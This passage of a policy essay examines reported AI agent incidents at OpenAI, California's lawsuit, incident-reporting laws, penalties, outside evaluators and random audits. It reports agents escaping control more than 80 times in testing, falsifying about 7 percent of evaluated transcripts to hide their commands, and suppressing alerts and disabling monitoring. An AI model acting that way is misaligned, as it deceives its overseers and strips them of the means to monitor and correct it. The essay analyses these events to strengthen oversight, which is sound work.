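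Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia does not seem to have noticed the intrusion. It found out only because OpenAI reviewed its own records and decided to send an email.

### More than 80 incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

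On those figures, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. The undisclosed ones may have been less serious, but outsiders can't check that without the details. The total comes from OpenAI, so it excludes any incidents the company missed.

OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company says that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This defense is partly fair, because The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither.

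Internal records may be unreliable even if the company is honest. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A provider therefore needs to keep its logs where its agents can't change them, for instance with an unrelated cloud provider.

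### What the reporting laws covered

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that these laws may not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The laws list four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could dispute each of these conditions.

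Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when little was known about whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR's later evidence of falsified transcripts makes it easier to show deception, but no easier to show the increase in catastrophic risk. When the laws do require a report, it needs little more than a date and a short summary.

They suggest that companies should report events likely to change the authorities' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. This seems a better test for a first report, because a company often can't know how serious an incident is until it has investigated, and it shouldn't have to find out before telling anyone.

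### Liability and deadlines

A provider that is liable for its customers' crimes can protect itself by reporting or refusing too many customers, while one that is liable for what its own agents do can protect itself mainly by controlling them better. Liability for a provider's own agents is easier to justify, and it does not depend on Kraakman's conditions for making one party answer for another.

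The amount has to be large enough to matter. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum roughly equals the value of the free API credits that METR used for its investigation. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. The lawsuit also asks the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

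Higher penalties would also give companies more reason to hide incidents. A law could reduce this problem by setting lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and much higher ones for those it conceals.

A deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, but only by shortening the delay between recording the breach and reporting it. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. A deadline that starts at discovery can even reward a company for not looking for breaches, so it needs to come with minimum standards for monitoring.

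Notices also have to reach someone who will act on them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that in some cases a company could send a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the incident. Governments would need a staffed contact point to receive the notice.

### Outside evaluators

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The public learned much more from their report than the state laws would have required OpenAI to disclose.

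But OpenAI set the limits of METR's review, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without an explanation in the report.

An evaluator that relies on a company for access may soften its criticism even if it takes no money. METR took no payment beyond the API credits, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The gatekeepers Tuch describes had a similar problem because they depended on the clients they monitored.

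More permanent arrangements have followed. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026). The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

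Evaluators who work inside a company for months should learn more than those who visit after an accident. But pre-release testing might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which involved an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator appointed them and the company could not end their access.

### Random audits

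A regulator could also inspect a random sample of a provider's records. This would cost less than a permanent presence and make hiding an incident riskier, because the provider could not predict which records the regulator would choose.

Auditors have to sample from the right records, because a random sample of all runs can miss rare incidents. If 80 of a billion agent runs involved a loss of control, a random sample of a million runs would contain 0.08 such cases on average, so the auditors would most likely find none.

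Auditors would do better with security alerts. If a company had 500 serious alerts in three months and mishandled five, an auditor who examined 100 at random would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the five. Such an audit could find an alert like the one of June 27. An auditor who saw that alert the same week might have asked why the test was still running.

An auditor who reviews only a provider's alerts can't find incidents that the provider's monitoring missed. To find those, a regulator could collect reports from victims such as Hugging Face and compare them with the provider's own, as tax authorities compare a marketplace's report with a seller's return. The regulator could also stage harmless escapes and record how long the provider takes to notice them.

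Either approach requires a legal right to see the records. California has subpoenaed OpenAI, but says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A law that creates random audits would therefore have to specify which records a provider must keep and how quickly it must hand them over, and set penalties high enough that refusing costs more than complying.
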